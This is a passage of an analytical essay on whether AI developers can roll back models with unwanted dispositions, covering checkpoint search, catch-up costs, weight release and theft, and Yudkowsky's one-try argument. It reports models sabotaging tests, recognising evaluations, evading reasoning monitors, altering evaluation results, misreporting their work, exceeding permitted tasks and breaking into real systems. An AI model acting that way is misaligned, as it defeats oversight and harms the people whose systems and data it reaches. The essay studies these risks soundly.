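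Even so, the developer is usually better placed than the lake manager. It can rerun a small version of the training with one suspected cause removed, compare the results over several seeds, and start each attempt from identical weights, which nobody can do with a lake. The main exception is text on the public web, because a developer can filter it but cannot stop other people from writing it.

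## A clean checkpoint that is found too late

Premise 4 of the argument from rollback is that the developer will detect a training shift and choose to roll back. A developer that discovers a bad disposition late may already have trained the model for many more months. It then has to work out how far back to go and whether the earlier model is still worth having.

### Finding the last clean checkpoint

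A halving search of the K2 Team's checkpoints would be easy if the disposition began at a single point, has persisted since and shows up in a reliable test. Searching 1,000 checkpoints would take about ten tests.

This method can tolerate occasional wrong results if each test is repeated. If a single run is right 95% of the time, all ten tests will be right only about 60% of the time, and one mistake can send the search into the wrong half. Running each test three times and taking the majority result raises the 60% to about 93%, provided the errors are independent.

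A clean checkpoint is harder to identify when the onset is gradual. Suppose the share of tasks on which a model sabotages its tests rises steadily from zero at the start to 5% at checkpoint 1,000. At checkpoint 100 the rate is 0.5%, and an evaluator who runs 100 tasks has a 61% chance of seeing no sabotage. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the evaluator needs about 600 tasks at checkpoint 100 and about 6,000 at checkpoint 10. The search will therefore end at a checkpoint where the disposition was too weak for the test to detect, and the developer may mistake that checkpoint for a clean one. In an extreme case, Khalifa and colleagues' models almost never cheated after fine-tuning on a few bad examples, but soon did once reward training began.

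Sometimes the only test available is the one that missed the disposition. Every checkpoint then passes, including the one the developer knows is bad. If the developer learned of the fault from an incident or a complaint, it can build a new test around that example and run it on all the old checkpoints. But the example comes from the newest model. If the disposition took a different form earlier in training, an old checkpoint could pass the new test and still have it.

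Models may also get better at recognising tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November 2026. OpenAI saw more signs of evaluation awareness (a model noticing that someone is testing it) than in GPT-6 Astra, released about eleven weeks earlier. In some tests the newer model was also better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. These are two released models, not two checkpoints from one run, but if the same thing happens within a run, an early checkpoint could fail a test that a later, worse one passes. The halving search could then end at almost any checkpoint, because it works only if all the clean results come before all the bad ones.

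Developers increasingly use their models to do this kind of investigation. In the report that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes having to guard against a model that alters evaluation code or results, or misleads researchers about experiments. A developer trying to date the onset of a deceptive disposition would therefore have to check whether a model wrote the test.

Some dispositions may have no clean checkpoint except the initial random weights. Tice and colleagues made models more or less misaligned by changing the documents in their initial training, and later training did not remove the difference. If a disposition comes from the earliest text a model saw, the developer has to train a new model.

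A cautious developer that doesn't know when the disposition arose will go back further than it probably needs to. If it arose between two and six months ago, the only safe choice is the six-month-old copy. That may discard four months of good training, which is a long time in AI development.

### How long it takes to catch up

Suppose the clean checkpoint is L months behind the frontier, meaning the best models that anyone has, and the developer rebuilds s times as fast as the frontier advances. After t months the frontier has moved on by t months of progress and the developer has covered st. The remaining gap is

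L − (s − 1)t

and it reaches zero after L/(s − 1) months. For L = 6 and s = 2, that takes six months. For s = 1 it never happens, because the developer stays six months behind for as long as both keep going.

| Months behind (L) | s = 1.25 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 4 | 16 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 6 | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
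| 12 | 48 months | 24 months | 12 months |

The delay is proportional to L, but the total loss grows faster. A late discovery puts the developer further behind and also keeps it behind for longer. If the loss in each month is proportional to the gap in that month, the total is proportional to the area of a triangle with height L and base L/(s − 1), or

L²/(2(s − 1))

Doubling L therefore quadruples the loss. Going back six months to be safe costs nine times as much as going back two.

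For a developer at the frontier, L is roughly the detection lag plus the time to trace the fault and choose a checkpoint. A developer with a lead can subtract that lead from L. If it is three months ahead of everyone else and has to go back two months, it is still ahead.

This formula is only a sketch, because progress comes in jumps when companies release new models, and s would change during the rebuilding. It also leaves out the option of keeping the faulty model in service while the replacement catches up, which would protect revenue but prolong whatever harm the model does.

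### How quickly an old model loses its value

A company cannot easily charge much for a model that is no better than an open-weight one, which anyone can download for free. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. By that measure, a frontier developer with L = 4 would be level with the open-weight models its customers could run themselves.

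The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that gain, so points convert only roughly to months.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months on the same index, but other measures put it higher. The figures in *Open models lag* that are based on public benchmarks may make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. An October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months. So the checkpoint might keep some commercial advantage for four months or for nearly eight, depending on what customers want it for.

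An old model can still be worth something after that, since customers also pay for reliable service and for products built around the model. But a half-year delay in detecting a problem, which would be short in the history of a lake, could use up most of a leading developer's advantage.

### Keeping what it would have refused

An example with invented figures shows how this changes the decision. Suppose that being one month behind costs a developer $10 million a month, that retraining costs $8 million for every month of training lost, and that s = 2. Going back L months then costs a total of 8L + 5L² million dollars.

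If the developer finds the disposition after a week, rolling back costs about $2.3 million. After six months, it costs $228 million. If the developer expects the disposition to cost it $100 million in lawsuits, lost customers and repairs, it would roll back only if it found the disposition within about three months and three weeks. After that, rolling back would cost more than keeping the model.

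For any expected harm between $2.3 million and $228 million, whether the developer keeps the disposition depends on when it discovers the problem, even though the disposition is equally bad whether it is found early or late. This is a kind of hysteresis in the developer's decision, not in the weights, which the developer could restore in either case.

The $100 million also includes only the harm to the developer. If users and other people would suffer another $400 million, the total expected harm would be $500 million, and rolling back at six months would be well worth the $228 million cost for everyone combined. The developer would still keep the model unless law or conscience made it consider the harm to others.

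Economists have long studied this kind of hysteresis. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Avinash Dixit, 1989) models a firm that must pay to enter a market, cannot recover the payment if it leaves, and faces a price that moves at random. For example, a firm might have running costs of 1 a year for each unit it sells, an entry cost of 4 and an interest rate of 2.5%, in a market where the price typically moves by about 10% a year. By simple accounting, the firm should enter when the price is above 1.10, which covers the running costs and the interest on the entry cost, and leave when the price falls below 1. In Dixit's model, it enters only when the price reaches about 1.47 and leaves only when the price falls to about 0.77.

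Between those two prices, the firm keeps doing whatever it was doing before. At a price of 1.20 it can be in the market or out of it, just as the hysteretic lake can be clear or turbid at an inflow of 0.05. A firm already in the market stays because it would have to pay the entry cost again if it left and the price recovered, and because it can learn more about where the price is going by waiting a little longer. This differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people persist because of money they have already spent.

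Like Dixit's firm, a developer has reason to wait, because it may be unsure how serious a disposition is and another month of evidence could show that it is trivial. But the firm can leave next year on the same terms as today, while the developer's clean checkpoint falls further behind every month and may not be worth restoring by the time there is proof. The developer can also keep a copy of the faulty model when it rolls back. If the disposition turns out to be harmless, the developer can reload that copy and lose only the time in between. Both differences favour rolling back early on a suspicion.

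David Collingridge described the same difficulty for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, change has become expensive and slow. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought their worst problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

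This is known as Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge advised assuming that some decisions will turn out wrong, favouring those that are easy to correct, and looking for errors early. Saving checkpoints follows that advice closely and makes correction easier, but going back still gets harder while the developer is finding out whether it needs to.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually full account of a training mistake whose cause the company found only after it had started training a successor model. OpenAI's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1, although the habit may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who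 had noticed a few goblins in its replies asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

At that point the numbers did not look alarming. A bigger increase with GPT-5.4 prompted another investigation, which found the first clue to the cause. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, and the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On those figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

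Researchers then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare answers produced during reward training. They compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. As the habit grew in answers given with the Nerdy instructions, it grew in nearly the same proportion in answers given without those instructions. Reusing the models' own outputs as training examples probably helped it spread.

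OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, about four months after the launch of GPT-5.1. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but by then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees who tried the new model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and many of its fine-tuning examples turned out to contain them.

OpenAI responded to the problem in GPT-5.5 by adding an instruction, which left the disposition in the weights. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which is never to mention goblins, pigeons and various other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the model to mention these creatures freely.

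OpenAI doesn't say whether it considered restarting the training of GPT-5.5. An expensive restart would have been hard to justify for a harmless quirk, so this case isn't evidence that the company would treat a dangerous disposition the same way. It is better evidence of how long it can take to find a cause. OpenAI had noticed the symptom and had a good deal of user data, but it still needed about four months to trace the cause, and by then the next model was under way.

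It also shows that how far a rollback sets a developer back depends on which checkpoint is clean enough. Returning to GPT-5, the model before the one in which OpenAI clearly saw the habit, would have been a major setback. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the index Epoch AI uses, and GPT-5.5 scores 158.2. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the same week as GPT-5.5, scores 151.6, about the same as GPT-5 given the margins of error. But if the goblins entered GPT-5.5 mainly through its fine-tuning examples, OpenAI could have reloaded a copy from just before that stage and repeated the stage with filtered data. That would have been a much smaller setback, though still far more work than adding an instruction.

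Cheap partial remedies generally make a rollback less likely, because they reduce the expected harm of keeping the current model. In the worked example, if an instruction cut the expected harm from $100 million to $20 million, the developer would keep the model if it found the fault after more than about six weeks, instead of nearly four months. Keeping the model is sensible if the instruction works as well as it seems to, but a bad choice if the instruction only hides the disposition from the tests.

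### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI was stricter with a later model that had a more worrying fault. On 28 September 2026 it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off" and that the model had not quite met the bar.

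The model was better in other ways, so OpenAI's decision meant giving up capability because of a disposition. *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, mentions gains in writing and in complex tasks done without human help.

But the alternative, GPT-6 Astra, was almost new. It had launched on 3 September, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), just 25 days before OpenAI shelved its successor. The company did not need to restore anything, since customers could keep using the current model. The GPT-4o rollback was similar, because the previous version had been out of service for only a few days. Both cases suggest that a developer will accept a small loss to avoid a bad disposition, but they do not show whether it would accept a large loss.

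24 Chasa reports that OpenAI still planned to use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6. A base model is what the developer has after the initial training on text, before the later stages that shape its behaviour. The plan makes sense if the deceptive behaviour came from those later stages, because OpenAI would return to a clean checkpoint and keep the most expensive part of the training. But if some of the behaviour came from the base model, future versions would start with it too.

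OpenAI launched the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the launch but does not specify whether the new model shares the earlier model's base. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by Mowshowitz, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work.

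That is worryingly similar to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. It could be a milder remnant of the same disposition, a new one that similar rewards produced, or a side effect of training for shorter answers. The public evidence doesn't settle which. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores should count as a decline, because newer models are better at recognising tests. That seems a fair reason to doubt that the delay solved the problem, but it doesn't prove that the new model is worse.

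### Promises to stop

A developer can try to avoid being trapped by promising, while it still has little to lose by stopping, that it will stop whenever it finds a certain danger. The promise is supposed to hold even if stopping would later mean losing much more.

Anthropic had made a promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable. It would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

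The pledge was about pausing, not rolling back, but both give competitors time. Making the pledge depend on a lead makes L part of the decision again. A company that is four months ahead could lose three and still be ahead, so under the new policy it might still stop. If a competitor were close behind, the company might not stop for the same danger.

A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But this argument applies whenever the race is close, which is also when developers have the least time to look for bad dispositions. The public therefore has little reason to expect a developer to go back to an old clean checkpoint just because one exists.

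Developers do sometimes stop without a binding promise. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems in the autumn of 2026, after a series of security incidents. Bloomberg reports that the company resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. But a developer that only pauses keeps its current model, so it loses less time than one that pauses for just as long and then spends months rebuilding.

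### Whether going back can become cheaper

After a rollback, the developer's staff still know which experiments failed, and they can still use the improved code and new tests. OpenAI, for example, gained better tools for auditing its models from the goblin investigation. If half of the past six months was spent on experiments that nobody needs to repeat, the developer could rebuild in three months, which corresponds to s = 2.

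This is probably the best reply to the pessimistic reading of the formula, because s is very unlikely to be as low as 1 for a developer redoing its own work. But knowledge doesn't shorten every part of the work. A large training run still needs a certain amount of computation, and a developer whose chips are all in use can only rebuild by taking chips away from its next model. The developer also has to change whatever caused the disposition, so it can't repeat the old training exactly.

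Open-weight developers offer a rough check on how fast a follower can catch up. They know much of what is possible from published work and from the closed models themselves, but this has not been enough to close the gap. Epoch AI found them four months behind in 2026, after an earlier estimate of three. They usually have less computing power than the leaders and cannot see the leaders' code, so their lag probably overstates how long a leading developer would take to recover after a rollback.

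Another reply is that competitors could slow down too. Under the formula, a developer that rebuilds no faster than the frontier advances never catches up. If an agreement or a law halved everyone else's speed but let this developer rebuild at its old speed, the developer would make up a six-month deficit in a year. A slowdown that applied equally to rebuilding would not close the gap, so the rules would have to exempt such repairs.

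Such an arrangement has some support in principle. Rai notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called for slower AI development in September 2026. Two months later Bloomberg described their companies as competing fiercely for business customers, with GPT-6.2 Astra appearing days before Anthropic's planned stock-market debut. An agreement could still come, but a developer deciding today what to do about an old checkpoint can't count on it.

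Finally, a grave enough harm would outweigh any lag, which limits the argument from cost. In the worked example, the developer keeps only dispositions whose expected cost to it is below $228 million. If it knew that its model would cause a disaster, it would presumably roll back even to a year-old checkpoint, or shut the model down.

But the developer would rarely know this. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, and the first evidence of a problem may be only a few odd transcripts. Suppose the disaster would cost the developer $50 billion. If its probability is 1%, the expected harm is $500 million and the developer should go back six months. If it is 0.2%, the expected harm is $100 million and the developer, considering only its own costs, should keep the model. No existing test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart.

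## Actions and copies that a rollback does not reach

Even if a developer finds a clean checkpoint in time and restores it, some of the damage may remain. Premise 3 of the argument from rollback is that the harm from a training shift lies in the weights. That was true of the loss spikes in the K2 Team's runs, because the damaged weights never left the team's machines and nobody used them. It is no longer true once a model has acted on other people's systems or someone outside the company has a copy of the weights.

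### Actions the model has already taken

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. One of the models powering the agents was an unreleased prototype. OpenAI (2026) reported later that month that it had deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and closed it to researchers. For that model, these steps did at least as much as a rollback would have.

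Hugging Face did much of the repair work. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had run their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and reached credentials (such as passwords and access keys) and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company then closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It also brought in outside specialists, informed the police and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

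Other companies also had work to do. OpenAI found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and that its models had used a few more accounts during other tests. It had to notify the owners of those services and tell a software supplier about flaws in the supplier's product.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it found six in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and harmful software from one model had run on 15 outside systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, but the review began only on 23 July. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying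 to reach the third when it published its account.

These incidents are imperfect evidence about training shifts. Anthropic attributes its own incidents mostly to a badly configured test environment, which restoring older weights would not have fixed. But the organisations would have had to make much the same repairs if a new disposition had caused the intrusions.

Some of those repairs resemble a rollback. Engineers can rebuild a server with software that the intruder has not touched, and a stolen password becomes useless once the system stops accepting it. No comparable repair exists for exposed private information. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained access in June to files on a portal for Australian medical statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify his government until 10 September.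 OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. If it had, the company could have deleted its own copies, but nobody could have replaced the patients' medical histories the way a bank replaces card numbers.

A rollback stops a faulty model from doing more harm but does not undo the harm it has already done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model carries out a million tasks a day and that one in a million does lasting harm. If the fault takes 90 days to detect, the model will have harmed about 90 people or organisations. That harm remains after the rollback, just as the old phosphorus remained in the mud of Shagawa Lake.

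Most of the damage in the 2026 incidents seems to have been reversible in the relative sense, since the victims could repair it with enough time and money. But people other than the developer did much of the repair, and they had no developer checkpoint to help them.

### Weights that the developer has published

OpenAI could return every ChatGPT user to the earlier GPT-4o in about a day because the model ran on machines OpenAI controlled. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do the same for users who have downloaded the weights, because it does not control their copies.

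The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, concludes that a "wholesale rollback" of published model weights is impossible. Websites that host a model can remove it, which stops many casual users from finding it, but anyone who has already saved the file can keep using it or post it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and products already built on the old version share its flaws.

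How much the remaining copies matter depends on who wants to keep the disposition. A company whose coding model tampers with tests would probably welcome a corrected version, but someone who uses a model for fraud would not want one that refuses. The people who keep an old version will therefore tend to include those who benefit from its fault.

A released model is harder to recall than a physical product because it can be copied. If a car maker recalls 10,000 cars and 99% of the owners bring them in, 100 dangerous cars remain. If 99% of the 10,000 people who downloaded a model delete it, 100 copies remain, and their owners could turn them back into 10,000 by the end of the day.

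Recalling weights is possible in principle, unlike reviving an extinct species, because everyone who has a copy could delete it. But no one has the means to make them do so. Authorities may have more influence over who runs a very large model than over who stores it. The K2 Team's largest model fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running it at full precision takes at least ten H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. A government could perhaps ask the companies that rent out such chips to refuse certain models, but this would not work for a small model that runs on a laptop.

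Developers can also try to make a model safer before they publish it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times as effectively as defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. It is uncertain how well any of these measures would withstand a determined attacker. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which surveys policy on open-weight models in several jurisdictions, found large differences in developers' safety practices and no commonly adopted standards.

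*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the premise that a model's risks spread "irreversibly once weights are released". It calls for research on tools to trace harmful models in circulation to their origin, because prevention alone will not be reliable. Tracing would help people find a faulty copy and perhaps identify who was responsible, but it would not remove the copy.

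Published model weights are hard to recall, whether the version is clean or faulty. This also has an advantage, because a user who dislikes an update can keep or return to the previous version, and a researcher can still examine it years later. However, nobody, including the developer, can roll back everyone else's copies.

### Weights that somebody has stolen

Weight exfiltration, in which someone copies weights out of the developer's control without authorisation, has similar consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes closed models as attractive targets because they cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are, on average, more capable than open ones. A thief could remove the safeguards without worrying about customers or reputation. As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, although intruders had breached leading AI companies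 in other ways.

If someone steals a copy of a model, a rollback changes only which version the developer runs. The thief still has the stolen version. The developer may not know about the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

A 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND sets out how developers could protect their weights. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company that one of the co-authors runs, the report describes 38 distinct kinds of attack and five levels of security. Level 1 can keep out amateurs, level 3 covers organised criminals and disloyal employees, and level 5 is for a developer that a hostile state has made a priority target.

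Developers do not publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk that the research group FAR.AI posted online, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. If that is still roughly right, a capable state could probably steal the weights of many leading models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that some of the missing protections, such as secure hardware supply chains, would take years to put in place.

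A developer that keeps checkpoints for a possible rollback has more files to protect from theft. The archive may include copies of the model from before safety training, which have no safeguards for a thief to remove. The extra risk is fairly small because safeguards are easy to remove anyway, and it is a reason to protect the archive well rather than delete it.

Knowledge is even harder to take back. A later RAND report covers algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training work better. Developers can keep weights on a few secure servers, but these ideas are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can reveal one in conversation. If the knowledge that helps a developer rebuild after a rollback leaks, other people can use it to build a model much like the one the developer withdrew.

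The worst version of this case would be a model whose unwanted disposition is to copy itself, because the outside copy would have the same disposition that the developer wanted to remove. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself in the three incidents. If one did, restoring a clean checkpoint would fix only the developer's own version, and the copy would remain outside the developer's control.

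### What a copy is worth as it ages

Both stolen and published copies go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and Epoch AI later estimated the gap at about four months. A stolen copy of a leading model is therefore worth little as a product after perhaps four months to a year, because by then anyone can download an equally good model for free.

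A copy of a model loses competitive value as better models appear, but its capacity for harm falls only if the defences against it improve. For example, suppose a model writes convincing fake letters from a bank asking customers to transfer their savings. Two years later, no one would pay for this model because much better ones exist, but its letters would still deceive as many people unless customers had become more careful or banks had improved their checks.

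Defences sometimes improve. If software companies use newer models to find and repair flaws, an old model will find fewer of them. But an organisation that hasn't updated its systems remains as exposed as before. A copy of the old model can itself also become more dangerous, because its owner can fine-tune it for a particular harmful purpose or give it better tools, and cheaper chips let more people run it.

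An old copy adds little to the risk of deliberate misuse once a better model is freely available, because a criminal would use the better one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "marginal risk" for the harm a release adds to what other models already make possible, and warns that small increases can add up over successive releases. The availability of better models matters less when a copy misbehaves without anyone asking it to. A company that installed a faulty model two years ago and never replaced it suffers from the fault whether or not better models exist.

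As a clean checkpoint ages, the developer becomes less willing to restore it, while a faulty copy outside the developer's control can do harm even if it is no longer competitive.

### A failure that prevents the next attempt

In the cases so far, the developer could still correct its own model, even when it could not undo the consequences. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* is about failures that take away the ability to correct anything. Yudkowsky argues that a project allows only one try if a large enough failure would prevent another. Smaller failures along the way may well be recoverable. His example is a shoe start-up, which can redesign a bad shoe many times. But if the company runs out of money, its founders cannot restart it from the beginning.

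The case closest to rollback is Viking 1, a lander NASA sent to Mars in 1975. Its engineers knew nobody could go there to repair it, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, after the lander had spent six years working on Mars, they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive instructions. As Yudkowsky points out, the error had destroyed the mechanism intended for recovering from errors. Attempts to regain contact failed.

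The engineers presumably still had the old software on Earth. In the terms of premise 2, this copy could have restored the earlier state exactly, but they no longer had a way to send and load it.

Yudkowsky does not think the radio link was a bad idea. He compares it to an aircraft's wings, which hold the aircraft up but do not make it weightless. The lander was still out of reach, and that would matter again if the equipment used to correct it had any fault.

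Yudkowsky then applies this to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If such a system could kill everyone, people can prepare for it only with experiments that would not kill everyone if they went wrong. Those experiments have to use weaker systems, or systems that are not in a position to overpower people. The limits that make the experiments safe also make their conditions different from the ones people are preparing for. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when a dishonest person also has good reason to return the ten dollars.

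The argument depends on a superintelligence being able to do such damage, which the post mostly takes as given. It also shows that there would be no second try after the worst failure, but not how likely that failure is. Still, the point about correction applies to much less dramatic cases, such as a developer losing control of its own data centre.

### What has to survive for a rollback to work

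A rollback requires people who still have a clean copy of the model, control the machines that run the model, and can decide to use the copy. A failure could remove any of these conditions.

An agent with access to the developer's storage could delete or alter the checkpoints. Keeping copies on equipment with no network connection makes this much harder. But those copies would not help if the faulty model were running on machines the developer could not switch off, as with a stolen copy. A rollback also depends on someone deciding to order it. If a model deceives its evaluators, no one will do so, because everyone will believe the current model is fine.

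Viking was vulnerable because its equipment for receiving corrections depended on the software that engineers were correcting. AI developers may be creating a similar dependence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that they now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work, and it calls for ways to verify that the supervising systems are trustworthy. If a monitoring model has the same bad disposition as the model it watches, the developer may never learn that it needs to roll back, even if its checkpoints are perfect.

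A little arithmetic shows how much rollback can contribute. Suppose that each attempt to build a safe and very capable model has three possible outcomes. It succeeds with probability p, fails in a way that people can correct with probability r, or fails in a way that disables correction with probability q. These add up to 1. After a correctable failure the developer rolls back and tries again, so the chance of succeeding eventually is

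p + rp + r²p + … = p/(1 − r) = p/(p + q)

If p is 20%, the result depends heavily on how the other 80% divides between the two kinds of failure.

| Correctable failure (r) | Failure that disables correction (q) | Chance of eventual success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 70% | 10% | 67% |
| 79% | 1% | 95% |

In every row, a single attempt succeeds only one time in five. Rollback makes more failures correctable, and if nearly all of them are, even a developer whose attempts usually fail will probably succeed eventually. Checkpoints can therefore make a very large difference.

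The formula treats all attempts as alike, but they would differ. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested paying more attention to irreversibility, because people who try again cannot undo the effects of the previous try. A founder who used up the money and annoyed the investors on the first attempt can try again, but with worse chances. Similarly, a developer that rolls back after a serious incident may start its second attempt when someone else has a copy of the faulty model. That could raise q each time. Each attempt could also raise p by teaching the developer something, and the main dispute about Yudkowsky's argument is over how much p would rise.

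### Whether earlier failures teach enough

The discussion under the post returned to several older replies to Yudkowsky, most of them responding to his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accused him of conflating two claims. One is that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first attempt at which failure would be irrecoverable. The other is that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano rejected the second claim and expected ordinary trial and error to teach researchers a great deal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar point, that people can still learn from failures short of an existential catastrophe, for example by catching an AI system in a failed attempt to take control.

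Yudkowsky replies that the question is whether people will learn enough. His example is another NASA mission, Mars Observer, which fell silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. NASA had test chambers on Earth, experience from earlier probes and an excellent understanding of the physics. The best guess is that fuel slowly leaked into the wrong pipes over 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky accepts that the mission would have failed sooner without the earlier lessons, but they were not enough because no test on Earth had reproduced those 11 months.

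The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher and one of the earlier critics, wrote in the comments that there will be critical tries, with some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of capability. He thinks work with weaker systems can lower that probability substantially, depending on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time, and how closely the systems resemble the stronger ones. He called the disagreement quantitative and said the post had not changed his mind about the quantity.

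Stories about space probes show that careful, experienced people can still fail on a new mission, but they don't show how much developers can learn about next year's model from this year's. The evidence on training shifts is mixed. Jose and Stastny could rerun training from the same weights, so they learned something about loopholes that other developers can use. Anthropic found its own intrusions because OpenAI had disclosed one first. But a model, unlike a probe's fuel valve, can behave well because it has recognised a test, and its developer can then draw the wrong lesson.

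A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested treating "first" and "critical" as matters of degree that people can change. Realistic tests make the dangerous attempt less of a first, and extra layers of monitoring make a failure less critical. But the commenter also expected several critical tries, because each generation of AI would help build the next. If each of two independent tries has a one-in-three chance of failure, the chance of failing at least once is 56%.

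The same commenter hoped that research on models' internal computation would catch some critical failures early enough to make them ordinary ones. Another participant replied that the developers would carry on anyway for fear that OpenAI would catch up. Similarly, a developer may decline to return to an old checkpoint even when it has the copy and the machines to do so.

On either side's view, rollback gives people more tries before a failure that disables correction, but none after it, however many clean checkpoints are still in storage. If Christiano and Carlsmith are right, each try before such a failure also improves the next.

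## Dependence on deployed systems and societal lock-in

People who use a model for months arrange their work around it, get used to its manner, and may stop practising things that it now does for them. A rollback does not reverse these changes, because they are not in the weights. Premise 3 of the argument from rollback, that the harm of a training shift lies in the weights, is therefore wrong when such changes do harm and outlast the model.

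How reliance on AI affects rollback depends on what people rely on. Some rely on one version of a model and lose something they want when the developer replaces it. Others rely on having some kind of AI. An older version will usually work for them, so they have little reason to resist a rollback, but they remain as dependent as before.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where people had been using it for about 15 months. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to. Free users did not get the model back, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*.

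OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. More time helps people move their work but does less for those attached to a particular model. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o* relays an analysis by Syracuse University researcher Huiqian Lai, first reported by Wired, of nearly 1,500 X posts from the week of the removal. Over 33% of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% as a companion. People who post about losing a model aren't typical users, so these figures don't describe ChatGPT's customers in general.

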